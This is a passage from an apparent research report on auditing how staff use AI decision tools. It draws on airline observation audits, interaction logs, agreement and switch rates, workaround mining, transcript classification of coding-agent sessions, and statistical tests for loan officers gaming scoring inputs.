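Failing to cross-check properly rarely affected the aircraft's path. The stored routes were so reliable that pilots had learned to expect no mistakes, and they tended to cut the check short when they were busy or a runway had changed. But failed cross-checks appear in the accident and incident reports. The working group compares the check to a seat belt, which makes no difference on most journeys. Someone who read only accident reports would overestimate the danger of skipping the check once, and the check might seem useless to an observer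 who saw only normal flights.

The group concluded that stricter procedures or more checks would not solve the problem. This probably applies to AI tools too. If a risk score is nearly always based on the right records, staff who must confirm those records every time will soon confirm them without looking.

Pilots also had to work around the automation. They regularly fell back on simpler autopilot modes, such as a fixed rate of descent, because the flight computer couldn't easily carry out what a controller had asked for. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned it and entered it into the computer. The designers had automated a smooth flight along a planned path, but much of the pilots' work was changing the plan.

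When crews' use of automation during climb and descent was rated poor or marginal, the choice and use of autopilot modes contributed in more than 40 percent of cases. Calling out and confirming each mode, as procedures required, didn't fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided it had thought ahead about what the automation would do and briefed each other in more detail than the procedures required. This difference came from the written accounts, and a form with only a "mode confirmed" box would have missed it.

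### Controllers, mechanics and ramp crews

Air traffic control has its own version, the Normal Operations Safety Survey. Merritt and Klinect report that the first trials, in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, were well received. In 2002 a major airline also began adapting the method for its dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground.

The FAA now promotes a version of these audits for maintenance and for ramp work, which includes loading and servicing parked aircraft. Observers are colleagues who volunteer and observe during their normal shifts. A company may manage one observation per shift or only two or three a week. Staff can refuse to be observed, and observers don't record names. One stated aim is to find workarounds that mechanics have developed because a tool or aircraft part is badly designed.

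An office with a few dozen staff could copy this arrangement more easily than a full airline audit. However, leaving a name off the form does little to protect one of four supervisors in a screening office, because colleagues would recognise them more easily than a pilot at an airline with thousands of pilots. Outside observers and results that combine several offices would protect staff better.

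### A form for an AI tool

The FAA's guide says that threat and error management can apply to other high-risk jobs if experts first study the work and draw up new lists of threats and errors. For AI tools, the list of errors is harder to draw up than the list of threats, because where the rules don't specify how much weight to give a score, as in Allegheny County, an observer can't say whether ignoring it was wrong. It is better to record what happened and judge it later.

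The form could have six codes, each with a time and a short note. The table applies them to an invented case in which a loan officer is handling an application from someone who earns $600 a week. The AI tool scores applications from 0 to 100 and recommends approval at 50 or above. Below 50 it shows a "refer" flag, and the officer can open a panel to see the score.

| Code | What the observer records | Invented case |
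|---|---|---|
| Output shown | What the software displayed without being asked | 10:09: "refer" flag beside the application |
| Opened | Whether the operator brought up the full output | 10:10: opens the panel and sees a score of 41 |
| Mentioned | Anything said about the output, and to whom | 10:11: tells a colleague that the tool is always harsh on weekly pay |
| Checked elsewhere | Any other source or person consulted about the output | 10:12: the colleague looks through the payslips |
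| Input re-entered | Old value, new value and new output | 10:14: changes monthly income from $2,400 to $2,600 with the payslips on the desk; the score rises to 52 |
| Decision | The decision, and any view expressed before the output appeared | 10:16: approves; expressed no earlier view |

The saved record might contain only an income of $2,600, a score of 52 and an approval, and it would count as a case in which the officer agreed with the tool. The form shows that the tool first recommended rejection, that the officer consulted a colleague and that the score changed because the officer changed the income.

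The form doesn't show whether this was input gaming. At the data-cleaning meeting, staff who know the lending rules could work out that the officer had first multiplied the weekly wage by four. A year has 52 weeks, so the correct monthly figure is $600 × 52 ÷ 12, or $2,600. The change was therefore a correction, but the officer looked for a mistake only after getting an unwelcome score. If officers never recheck the income of applicants who score above 50, mistakes in those applicants' favour will remain. It would take many cases to see this pattern.

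Each code also needs separate entries for "no" and "could not tell". An observer who can't see the second monitor doesn't know whether the operator opened the panel. If the form records such cases as "no", the results will overstate silent non-use.

The form should have space for conditions that the operator didn't cause, such as a long queue, missing records, a slow system or an output that contradicts the documents. These are the equivalent of threats in airline audits. The form also needs space for a written account of workarounds that the codes don't cover.

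To calibrate observers, the employer could have two of them code the same 100 recorded cases. Suppose both see an informal check in 6 cases, each sees one in 4 cases where the other sees none, and neither sees one in the remaining 86. They agree on 92 of the 100 cases, but on only 6 of the 14 in which at least one of them saw a check. For rare behaviours, the second figure is a much better measure of whether they are using the code in the same way.

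Non-jeopardy would need some changes for office work. A child-protection observer who sees a screener overlook a child in immediate danger has to speak up, as an observer in a cockpit would. The agreement should list such exceptions in advance and specify what happens to the operator afterwards. Leaving dates and case numbers off the form also prevents researchers from matching an observation with the software's interaction log. An outside researcher could hold the key that links the two and destroy it after matching them, but operators would have to agree to this.

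### How many cases to observe

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a proportion p of cases. The chance that it doesn't occur in one case is 1 − p, so the chance that it doesn't occur in any of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the employer needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The table compares the result with the chance of seeing the behaviour in 50 cases, the FAA's suggested minimum for each type of aircraft.

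| How often the behaviour occurs | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99% |
| 5% | 59 | 92% |
| 1% | 299 | 39% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 22% |

A quick approximation is 3 divided by p. The calculation also works in reverse. If observers watch 59 independent cases and never see input gaming, the employer can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in less than about 5 percent of cases.

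All this assumes that the observer recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If observers notice only half of the informal checks, a check that happens in 5 percent of cases will appear in 2.5 percent of their forms. They would then need 119 cases instead of 59.

Measuring a change takes many more observations than seeing something once. In an example in the FAA's guide, an airline finds unstable approaches on 16 percent of flights in one audit and 12 percent in the next, and concludes that its changes worked. If each audit covered 300 flights, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.16 × 0.84/300 + 0.12 × 0.88/300), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from a rise of about 1.5 points to a fall of 9.5, so the improvement could be due to chance. The airline would need nearly 600 flights in each audit for the interval to exclude zero.

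Cases handled by the same person are rarely independent. A screener who ignored the score this morning will probably ignore it this afternoon. If observers watch m cases from each person, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between cases handled by the same person. It is 0 if one person's cases are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person always does the same thing.

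Suppose observers watch 300 cases, ten from each of 30 screeners, and ρ is 0.3. The effective sample is 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81. Watching three cases from each of 100 screeners instead would raise it to about 188. ICAO's manual takes the most cautious approach and counts two flights with the same crew as one crew. It recommends about 50 crews for a large fleet and 30 for a smaller one, and treats fewer than 25 as case studies.

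The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing a rare behaviour. It also assumes that the people observed represent a larger group. An office that observes all 30 of its screeners, and wants to know only about them, doesn't lose precision in this way, but it should still observe each of them several times, on different days.

Observers cause the same problem. If each of 20 observers covers 15 cases, a lenient observer affects all 15. With a correlation of only 0.1 between cases seen by the same observer, 300 cases give about as much precision as 125 independent ones. Calibrating the observers lowers this correlation, so a day of calibration may improve the audit more than another day of observing.

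### When the procedure may be wrong

LOSA counts any departure from a written procedure as an error, even if it does no harm. Joseph and Moulin object that violations are often deliberate decisions by experts, who may find a procedure incomplete, too complex or at odds with more important goals. They argue that auditors who record these decisions as errors miss a chance to learn from them.

Unstable approaches are one example. When an approach falls outside the airline's limits, crews are supposed to abandon the landing and go around. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, only about 3 percent of unstable approaches ended in a go-around, while 87 percent led to a safe landing within all limits. Of the crews who went around, 98 percent exceeded some other limit, such as the maximum speed for the wing flaps. This suggests that going around was harder than the procedure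 allowed for, though it doesn't prove that landing was the better choice, since exceeding a flap speed is less serious than running off the end of a runway.

The method's supporters reply that an audit can reveal a bad procedure as well as a careless crew. The FAA's guide says that if 5 percent of crews omit a callout, the problem may be with those crews, but if 50 percent do, the problem is probably the procedure. This is a sensible rule of thumb, although how common a shortcut is does not settle whether it is dangerous or an improvement.

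Another reply to the idea that deliberate violations are mostly harmless expertise is that they tend to accompany other problems. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, flights with more intentional non-compliance also had more mismanaged threats and errors, though the average number of threats was about the same. However, the same observer recorded both the non-compliance and the mismanagement, and might have judged a crew more harshly after seeing it break a rule. An average across all rules also can't show whether any particular rule is worth keeping.

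At the data-cleaning meeting, people check errors against the manual without asking whether the manual is right. There is even less reason to defer to the manual for a new AI tool, because its writers have seen little of the work. Neutral codes keep the writers' assumptions out of the data, but the employer would still need to compare the results of cases with and without a workaround to find out whether it helps.

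Joseph and Moulin's other main complaint is that observers don't talk to the pilots about the flight afterwards. An observer in the jump seat can't tell whether a pilot forgot a step or skipped it on purpose, yet the form has different codes for the two. The developers left out a debriefing because pilots might feel assessed and their explanations could distort the data. Joseph and Moulin think a careful debriefing could avoid both problems.

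Debriefing operators is more important with an AI tool, because observers often can't tell from the form alone whether an operator was gaming the tool or correcting it. Asking about each case straight away would make operators self-conscious about the next one. A reasonable compromise is to wait until an operator's last observed shift, then discuss a few cases under the same non-jeopardy promise. The form should keep the observer's original entry next to the operator's explanation.

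The French reviewers also warn against confusing the errors that observers see most often with those that happen most often. Checklist mistakes are easy to notice because everyone knows what the pilots should do. An office audit would similarly tend to overrepresent informal checks relative to silent non-use, which is harder to see.

Finally, software changes faster than cockpits. The FAA's guide allows 6 to 12 months for an audit and recommends repeating it every three years. An employer that updates its AI tool every few months would get results for a version that staff no longer use. A few observations every week, as in ramp work, would suit such a tool better, provided observers record the version on every form.

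## Interaction logs and the limits of agreement rates

An observer with a form might watch a few hundred cases. An interaction log covers every case that passes through the software, including cases handled by operators who would refuse an observer, and recording each extra case costs almost nothing. But developers usually design logs for finding faults, so the logs often leave out what an employer needs to know about how operators use an AI tool.

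### What the log has to record

To study how loan officers use the scoring tool from the earlier invented case, in which officers open a panel to see the score, a bank would need most of these entries:

| Event | What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The output appears | Time, exact output, inputs and version of the tool | Officers can react only to what was on the screen |
| The officer opens or closes the panel | Both times, and whether another window covered it | Separates outputs that nobody opened from those that somebody opened and set aside |
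| The officer gives a first judgement | The decision and time, before the output appears | Provides a decision to compare with the final one |
| The officer changes an entry | Old value, new value and new output | Keeps versions that the final record would overwrite |
| The officer edits a draft | The text the tool offered and the text the officer sent | Shows how much of the draft survived |
| The officer decides | The decision and time | Needed for every other comparison |
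| The officer overrides the tool | The output, the reason and when the officer wrote it | Separates reasons given at the time from later ones |

The log should store the exact output shown to staff. If analysts recalculate it later, as they did with Allegheny County's faulty scores, some of the disagreements they count will be with numbers that staff never saw. The log should also record when an output fails to load, or an outage will look as if staff chose not to use the tool.

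Some of the fullest logs come from coding agents, AI tools that edit files and run commands on a developer's instructions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These contain the developer's prompts and the agent's replies and actions. They also show whether a person or the agent wrote each line of the finished code, so researchers can see which of the agent's work the developer kept.

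### Opening, viewing, overriding and editing

The open rate is the share of outputs that operators opened. A low rate is good evidence of non-use if operators can't see the output without opening it. A high rate is much weaker evidence of use, because operators can open an output and then dismiss it, as the breast radiologists did with almost every AI result.

Viewing time is an unreliable measure of attention because a timer that runs while the panel is open also counts time the operator spends on a phone call. Comparing an operator's times across outputs is more informative. An operator who spends 6 seconds on outputs they expected and 40 seconds on surprising ones is probably reading them. One who spends 6 seconds on both may be a fast reader or may not be reading at all.

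To calculate an override rate, the employer has to decide which cases to count. In Allegheny, mid-range scores set no default, so staff can't override them. If 40 of 100 reports have a default and staff override 10, the rate is 25 percent of reports with a default but 10 percent of all reports. A low rate can mean that the tool is usually right, that operators defer to it, or that they don't want to write an explanation. The reasons operators give for overrides help, but they cover only disagreements, and hardly any system records why operators agreed.

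For drafts and code, the closest equivalent to an agreement rate is the share of the output that users keep. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 59.4 percent of the code their agents wrote. They chose not to keep most of the rest, often without saying so in the chat, so a transcript alone would not show the rejection. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the finished code, developers kept 65 percent. The researchers note that this code may have suited the task better, or developers may have examined it less.

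A survival rate of zero doesn't prove that the agent went unused either. In a quarter of sessions, people wrote all the finished code themselves and used the agent for other things, such as understanding existing code or finding bugs. Similarly, a caseworker could discard a letter the tool drafted but keep its main argument.

### Why agreement is not reliance

The agreement rate requires only the tool's output and the final decision, so almost any employer can calculate it. A high rate does not necessarily mean that operators rely on the tool, because a competent operator will often independently reach the same decision as an accurate tool.

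Suppose loan officers never look at the tool. An officer is right with probability h and the tool with probability a, there are only two possible decisions, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, which happens in ha of cases. They also agree if both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same. This happens in (1 − h)(1 − a) of cases. The agreement rate with no use at all is therefore

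A₀ = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a).

If officers are right 85 percent of the time and the tool 90 percent, A₀ is 0.765 + 0.015, or 78 percent.

The agreement rate is even higher for rare events. Suppose the officer and the tool each flag 5 percent of applications as possible fraud, independently of each other. Both flag 0.25 percent and neither flags 90.25 percent, so they agree on 90.5 percent. Yet the officer flags only one in 20 of the applications that the tool flags. An employer should therefore report agreement on flagged cases separately.

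If the tool only ever moves officers towards its own answer, the share of decisions it changed is the observed rate minus A₀. With an observed rate of 85 percent, that would be 7 in 100. But A₀ depends on how accurate officers would be without the tool, which the bank can't directly measure once they are using it. If they would be right 80 percent of the time, A₀ is 74 percent and the tool changed 11 decisions in 100; at 90 percent, it changed only 3.

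The errors may not be independent either, because an unusual application could mislead both the officer and the tool. If c is the share of cases in which both are wrong, the general formula is

A₀ = h + a − 1 + 2c.

With the original accuracies of 85 and 90 percent, c can range from 0 to 0.10. Officers who don't rely on the tool at all can therefore agree with it 75 to 95 percent of the time, so an observed rate of 85 percent is compatible with officers never opening the panel.

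Statisticians often correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

Here A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected if both gave each answer as often as they do now, but at random. In the fraud example kappa is zero, as it should be. But suppose half the loan applications deserve approval, and the officer and the tool are each as accurate on good applications as on bad ones. Both then approve half the applications, so E is 0.5. An officer who never looks at the tool still gets a kappa of (0.78 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.56, because kappa removes only the agreement expected by chance, and the officer and the tool also agree because both are good at the job.

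Operators with a low agreement rate may still be relying on the AI. Some of the sepsis physicians turned poor advice into a similar but better treatment. A log would count this as disagreement, although the advice had probably influenced them.

### Asking for a decision first

None of these calculations includes the decision the operator would have made alone. The software can approximate that decision by asking for a first judgement before it displays the tool's output. The employer can then calculate a switch rate, which is how often the operator changed to the tool's answer when the first judgement differed from it.

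With the same accuracies and independent errors, officers' first judgements would match the tool's on 780 of 1,000 applications and differ on 220. If officers then switch to the tool's answer on 55 of those 220, the switch rate is 25 percent, but the agreement rate rises only from 78 to 83.5 percent. The switching would therefore be hard to notice without the first judgements.

The bank would also want to know whether officers switch in the right cases. The tool is right in 135 of the 220 disagreements and the officer in 85. If officers choose their 55 switches at random, their accuracy rises from 85 percent to about 86. If they switch only when the tool is right, it rises to 90.5. To find out, the bank needs to know the correct decisions, which is difficult because it never learns whether the loan applicants it rejected would have repaid.

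Asking for a first judgement makes operators think about the case before they see the output, which may improve their decisions. But as with the Douglas County teams, operators could be reluctant to reverse a stated view, and the switch rate would then understate how much they rely on the tool when its output appears first. The extra step also takes time. If each first judgement took 30 seconds, an office making 80 decisions a day would need 40 minutes for them.

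Busy operators who must enter a first judgement before seeing the tool's output may enter anything to get past that step. Some of this can be visible in the log, for example if an officer always enters "approve" within two seconds. A sensible compromise is to ask for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases. This reduces the burden, and the employer can compare the final decisions in those cases with the rest to see whether asking has changed them.

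### Searching event logs for workarounds

Process mining reconstructs how people carry out a task by putting the logged events of each case in order. One version, conformance checking, compares each case with the official procedure. This works poorly if the procedure is incomplete, so some methods instead look for cases that differ from most others.

SWORD, a framework of the second kind, has 22 patterns that may indicate a workaround. Analysts can use 13 of them without knowing much about the workplace. These include an immediately repeated action, an unusual number of people working on a case, and a long delay between an event and its entry in the system. For most patterns, the analyst calculates how many standard deviations a case is from the average. If loan decisions take 9 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 3, a decision that takes 24 minutes scores 5. An expert then judges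 whether each of the highest-scoring cases involved a workaround.

Researchers tried nine patterns on a week of records from University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, covering 341 emergency visits and 31 stays on a nursing ward. They showed the results to one doctor from each department. Each pattern revealed at least one workaround in the emergency room, but several revealed the same ones, so the total was seven types in the emergency room and four on the ward.

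One workaround was discovered because some emergency visits seemed to last more than three days. The software wouldn't discharge patients until staff had completed certain checks, some irrelevant to the patient's illness. When the department was busy, nurses sent patients home anyway and listed them as elsewhere in the hospital until someone had time to enter the checks.

Each doctor spent only an hour and a half, whereas earlier studies based on interviews and observation had needed 20 to 30 hours of experts' time. The study found 11 types of workaround, but its hit rate for individual cases is unknown. The doctors mostly judged summaries of the highest-scoring cases, and the results don't show what share of those cases involved a workaround or how many workarounds had low scores.

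Searching for unusual cases also works badly when nearly everyone uses the same workaround. If most screeners ignore mid-range scores, such as 12, the unusual cases are those in which a screener takes one seriously.

In *Forging the LongSWORD*, Lohr, Bartelheimer and colleagues (2024) adapted the framework with two industrial organisations and added two cross-case patterns, so that analysts can see how one person's workaround affects other people's work.

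An employer that knows about a workaround can use logs to see how common it becomes. Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, tracked ten known workarounds in healthcare. Some remained stable, while others changed gradually or suddenly. Workers seemed to adopt a workaround when they needed it, rather than all together after one person discovered it. If the same is true of AI tools, correcting the one operator known for a workaround will do little to stop it, because others with the same problem will come up with it themselves.

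### Tools the employer did not supply

A tool's own log doesn't record what operators do with other tools. The log that Ulloa and colleagues used at Microsoft, for instance, covered only one product. Network traffic can cover any online tool, because each connection shows which service the device contacted.

*Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens* (Hu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) tested this for three weeks with university students, most of them graduate engineers. The students' devices sent their traffic through a research server, which recorded site names, times and the amount of data, but no content. Of 203 devices, 180 contacted at least one AI service. Most sessions were short, and use rose sharply in the last week of term, although few students reported a change.

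The researchers had difficulty deciding what counted as AI use. Google puts AI summaries in its search results, so they counted visits to google.com as traffic to Gemini, Google's AI model. One device made 48,154 requests in this category but only 595 to any other AI service. Its owner could have been a heavy AI user or someone who searches the web a lot. The researchers therefore left Gemini out of their totals. An employer would face the same problem whenever a familiar program gains an AI feature.

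The records also describe devices, not people, and students could switch the logging off. At work, an operator can avoid the company network by using a phone with mobile data. Even when the network records a visit to ChatGPT, the record can't show whether the operator asked about a case or something unrelated to work.

Keystrokes offer another indirect sign. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, Fowles, Falor and colleagues (2026) used the share of pasted characters in programming assignments as evidence of AI use. The share rose significantly between a course that banned AI and a later one that allowed it. That rise fits greater AI use, but people also paste text from other sources. Nurses on the Utrecht ward, for example, copied from old treatment overviews. Paste counts also miss operators who read an AI answer on a phone and retype it.

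### Classifying transcripts at scale

If the AI tool is a chatbot or an agent, the log includes what the operator wrote to it. Another language model can then classify far more transcripts than researchers could read. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, did this with 20,574 coding sessions:

1. A model read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. It found 29,896.
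2. The model went through these again to check whether the transcript supported each one, and kept 16,118. In the first round it had sometimes marked behaviour that it considered wrong although the developer hadn't complained.
3. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent of them to be genuine.
4. The model labelled each episode, and the researchers compared a sample of 100 with human labels.

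Without the second step, the researchers would have reported nearly twice as many episodes. In the fourth step, the model's labels matched the human labels 96 percent of the time on whether the developer and agent visibly resolved the problem, but only 64 percent of the time on how much damage the problem caused. The two human researchers agreed with each other on the damage only 71 percent of the time, so the model's lower match rate is partly due to how hard damage is to judge.

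Tang and colleagues reported simple agreement between raters because kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is much more common than the others. But simple agreement can be misleadingly high in the same situation, as in the fraud example. For a rare behaviour such as input gaming, it is better to check how many of the model's positive labels are correct and how many real cases it misses.

The results also depend on what counts as an objection. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after 45.7 percent of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) instructs a classifier to count a question that doubts the agent's choice as a correction, but not a request for an explanation. "Why did you leave out the father's income?" could be either. An employer comparing departments would need to use the same instructions for all of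 them and have people check a sample from each.

Classifiers can also estimate who makes decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude, the company's AI model. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do, but only 20 percent of those on how to do it.

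Anthropic checked some of its labels against the software's automatic records. More than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This supports that label well, but no automatic record can confirm who made a decision. If a user says nothing about the agent's plan, the transcript can't show whether they considered it carefully or never read it.

### Approving and interrupting agents

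Agents often ask for permission before they act, so their logs can include a long series of approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of the coding agent's requests to take a single action but rejected 39 percent of its proposed plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click without reading.

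That is plausible, and users often reject plans, which shows that they are willing to say no. But a 97 percent agreement rate doesn't establish that users approve requests carelessly. If 3 percent of requests deserved refusal, a user who read every request carefully would also approve 97 percent. Users may also expect to revise a plan, whereas most single commands are routine. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly.

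The 97 percent approval rate also excludes actions for which users had turned off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these requests. An approval rate should always be reported with the share of actions that triggered a permission request.

Interruptions are a more active form of supervision. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. An employer that counted only approvals might conclude that these users had stopped supervising. The underlying study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), warns that individual approvals may decline partly because the software asks about every action by default and users change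 that setting to their preference.

### Checks that leave no trace

Nurses in Utrecht sometimes phone the pharmacy to ask whether a prescription has arrived instead of looking it up. The researchers know this from interviews, because the hospital's software records neither the call nor the answer. When a loan officer asks a colleague a question, the log shows only a pause, and a coffee break would look the same.

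Work done on paper can make the log wrong as well as incomplete. When nurses on a busy day shift write patients' vital signs on paper, the night shift may enter them later. The log then records the wrong person, and possibly the wrong time, for the work. If an officer works out a decision on paper before opening the AI tool, the log may show the score appearing a few seconds before the decision, as though the officer had accepted it.

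Use of private devices is even harder to account for. An operator who uses a chatbot on their own phone to ask about a case leaves a transcript that the employer can't access. The only trace in the employer's systems may be a decision that took slightly longer than usual.

These gaps can make careful operators look careless. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* studied nearly 10,000 conversations and compared those in which Claude produced something finished, such as a document or a program, with those in which it didn't. Users who received a finished product were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. The Decoder's news article on the study, *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*, concluded that people check less when the output looks polished.

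But people can check a finished document outside the chat, or run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* acknowledges that users may evaluate output outside the conversation. The transcripts can't show whether people checked less or checked elsewhere.

An employer could add a button for operators to record that they checked an output another way, but busy operators would often forget to press it. A better option is to have an observer sit with operators for a few shifts and note what they do during long pauses. If a third of the pauses were checks, the employer could use that share to estimate how many checks the log misses, provided operators don't consult colleagues more often when someone is watching.

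## Detecting inputs altered to get a wanted result

A single changed entry rarely shows whether an operator was gaming the tool or fixing a mistake, but the two should leave different patterns over thousands of cases. Mistakes occur in all kinds of cases, while operators have a reason to game the tool mainly when the true entries give an answer they don't want.

### A bank that kept every attempt

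The best evidence comes from *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), a study of 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's AI tool was a statistical model that rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It combined an external credit score, personal details such as age, the customer's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and liabilities.

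The software rejected any application with a rating worse than a cut-off, and the loan officer could not override the rejection. But the officer could change an entry and ask for a new rating. Officers made 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application, and made 69 attempts on one application.

Officers had good reason to try again, because they earned a fee for each loan whether or not the customer repaid it. The average fee was about 20 times what an officer gained by improving an accepted applicant's rating by one step, so getting an applicant past the cut-off mattered far more than the exact rating. Managers also ranked officers at least once a week.

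The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt and deleted the rest. One risk-management system archived them all, but loan officers generally didn't know this, and the bank's own risk managers rarely used it. The archive contains this application for a €4,000 loan, made on the afternoon of 4 May 2009, when applicants needed a rating of 11 or better:

| Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | Result |
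|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Software rejects it |
| 4:14:28 | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Software rejects it |
| 4:15:00 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but the officer rejects it manually |
| 4:15:31 | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Software rejects it |
| 4:16:23 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

The official record contained only the last row, which looks like an ordinary loan to a customer who owed €10,000. The first and last rows together could reflect a correction, if the officer had at first counted a debt the customer had already repaid. The fourth attempt makes that hard to believe, because the officer entered €19,000, got a rejection and went back to €10,000 within a minute. Berg and colleagues chose this case because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour was.

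### Attempts that followed the cut-off

The cut-off was a rating of 14 until the end of 2008. On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened it to 11 because of the financial crisis, without changing the rating model or the officers' targets. The average number of attempts depended on the first rating and on which cut-off applied:

| First rating | Attempts when the cut-off was 14 | Attempts when the cut-off was 11 |
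|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

When the rule changed, the jump in attempts moved from between ratings 14 and 15 to between 11 and 12. This shift helps rule out the explanation that officers make more mistakes when entering the complicated finances of applicants with poor ratings. Officers made 43 percent more attempts for applicants rated 12 after the change, and those applicants' finances probably didn't become much more complicated overnight. Attempts for applicants with the best ratings hardly changed, so officers hadn't started to rerun everything.

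This shows that rejection led to more attempts, but not that the new entries were false, since a conscientious officer would also look for mistakes after a rejection. Berg and colleagues therefore checked which customers later defaulted. If officers were correcting mistakes, customers who needed many attempts should default about as often as others with the same final rating. If officers were entering false figures, those customers should default more often.

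Loans with more than two attempts were riskier, but only where gaming could have got them past the cut-off. Among loans that just passed the old cut-off, with a final rating of 14, 12.1 percent of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1 percent of those with one or two. For loans that just passed the new cut-off, the figures were 10.1 and 7.8 percent. At better ratings there was no clear difference.

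Across all loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a 10–15 percent higher default rate, after controlling for differences between customers, loans and officers. Since the average default rate was about 2.5 percent, this relative increase amounts to 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points.

Honest corrections could explain part of the gap at the cut-off. Each rating covers a range of risk, and an applicant whom an officer correctly moves from 12 to 11 will often be at the riskier end of 11. Under the old cut-off, default rates for neighbouring ratings differed by less than 3 points, so honest corrections can't easily explain a gap of 5 points. The later gap of 2.3 points is less conclusive.

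About 16 percent of applications that failed at the first attempt had passed by the last. The rate of gaming could be lower, because some of these changes were presumably honest, or higher, because some officers may have entered false figures from the start.

In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues add that manipulation was widespread among officers, and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. The timing is further evidence of gaming, since the bonus depended on a year's lending and there is no obvious reason for honest mistakes to increase then. They estimate that these incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

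### Tests for other records

Few employers have an archive like this one, but they can look for similar signs in the records they do have.

**Altered inputs can make scores pile up just on the wanted side of a threshold.** Checking for this requires only the final scores. The invented loan tool from earlier recommends approval at 50 or above. Suppose each score in the forties usually has about 400 applications, but 49 has 320 and 50 has 480. Chance would typically move such counts by about 20 (the square root of 400), so a shift of 80 in each is very unlikely to be an accident. In Allegheny County, where a score of 18 can trigger the high-risk default, altering inputs to avoid it would produce too many reports at 17.

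A pile-up of cases just above the threshold shows that something is moving cases across it, but not what, because officers who honestly recheck only rejected applications would also produce one. The employer could check a random sample of the cases just above the threshold against the original documents, or wait to see whether those cases turn out worse, as Berg and colleagues did. A child-protection agency would find it much harder to compare outcomes, because it often never learns what would have happened to a family it didn't investigate.

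The pile-up test should use final scores. The bank's first-attempt ratings showed no detectable pile-up at the cut-off, which suggests that officers were mostly reacting to rejections, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest pile-up. An experienced officer may also know which figure will pass and enter it the first time, leaving a single attempt that looks honest. Officers who had recently run the model the most made loans that defaulted more often, and Berg and colleagues suspect that practice had made them better at manipulating it.

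**Edits to fields that are hard to verify.** After a failed first attempt, the bank's officers changed the entries behind the financial score in the applicant's favour. The external credit score and the account history, which officers could hardly influence, barely changed. Reductions in recorded costs and liabilities predicted defaults, but increases in income and assets did not. Berg and colleagues point out that an officer needs documents to add income but can simply leave out a debt.

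Honest corrections should go in both directions and include fields that somebody checks. The test is less reliable when a field is hard to get right as well as to verify. Customers forget debts and misremember balances, so an honest officer will also edit liabilities more often than age. The direction of the edits is therefore more informative than their number.

Adding a reviewer may just lead people to manipulate different inputs. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Part of each rating came from the loan officer's answers to seven questions on subjects such as management quality. Officers proposed higher ratings when a second employee had to approve them, and the second employee reversed part of the inflation. More experienced officers inflated the parts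 that reviewers were least likely to correct. An auditor who checked only the entries reviewers had changed would therefore miss the most skilful manipulation.

Short gaps between attempts can suggest altered inputs, because trying another number takes seconds, while phoning a customer or finding a payslip takes longer. At the bank, among loans with more than one attempt, a tenfold reduction in the time per attempt went with a default rate only about 0.2 percentage points higher. Officers can also correct a typing error in seconds, or wait an hour before entering a false figure, so timing is most useful alongside the values entered. Someone who changes 2,300 to 23,000 within ten seconds is probably adding a missing zero, but someone who moves a figure down, up and down again until the application passes probably isn't correcting a typing error.

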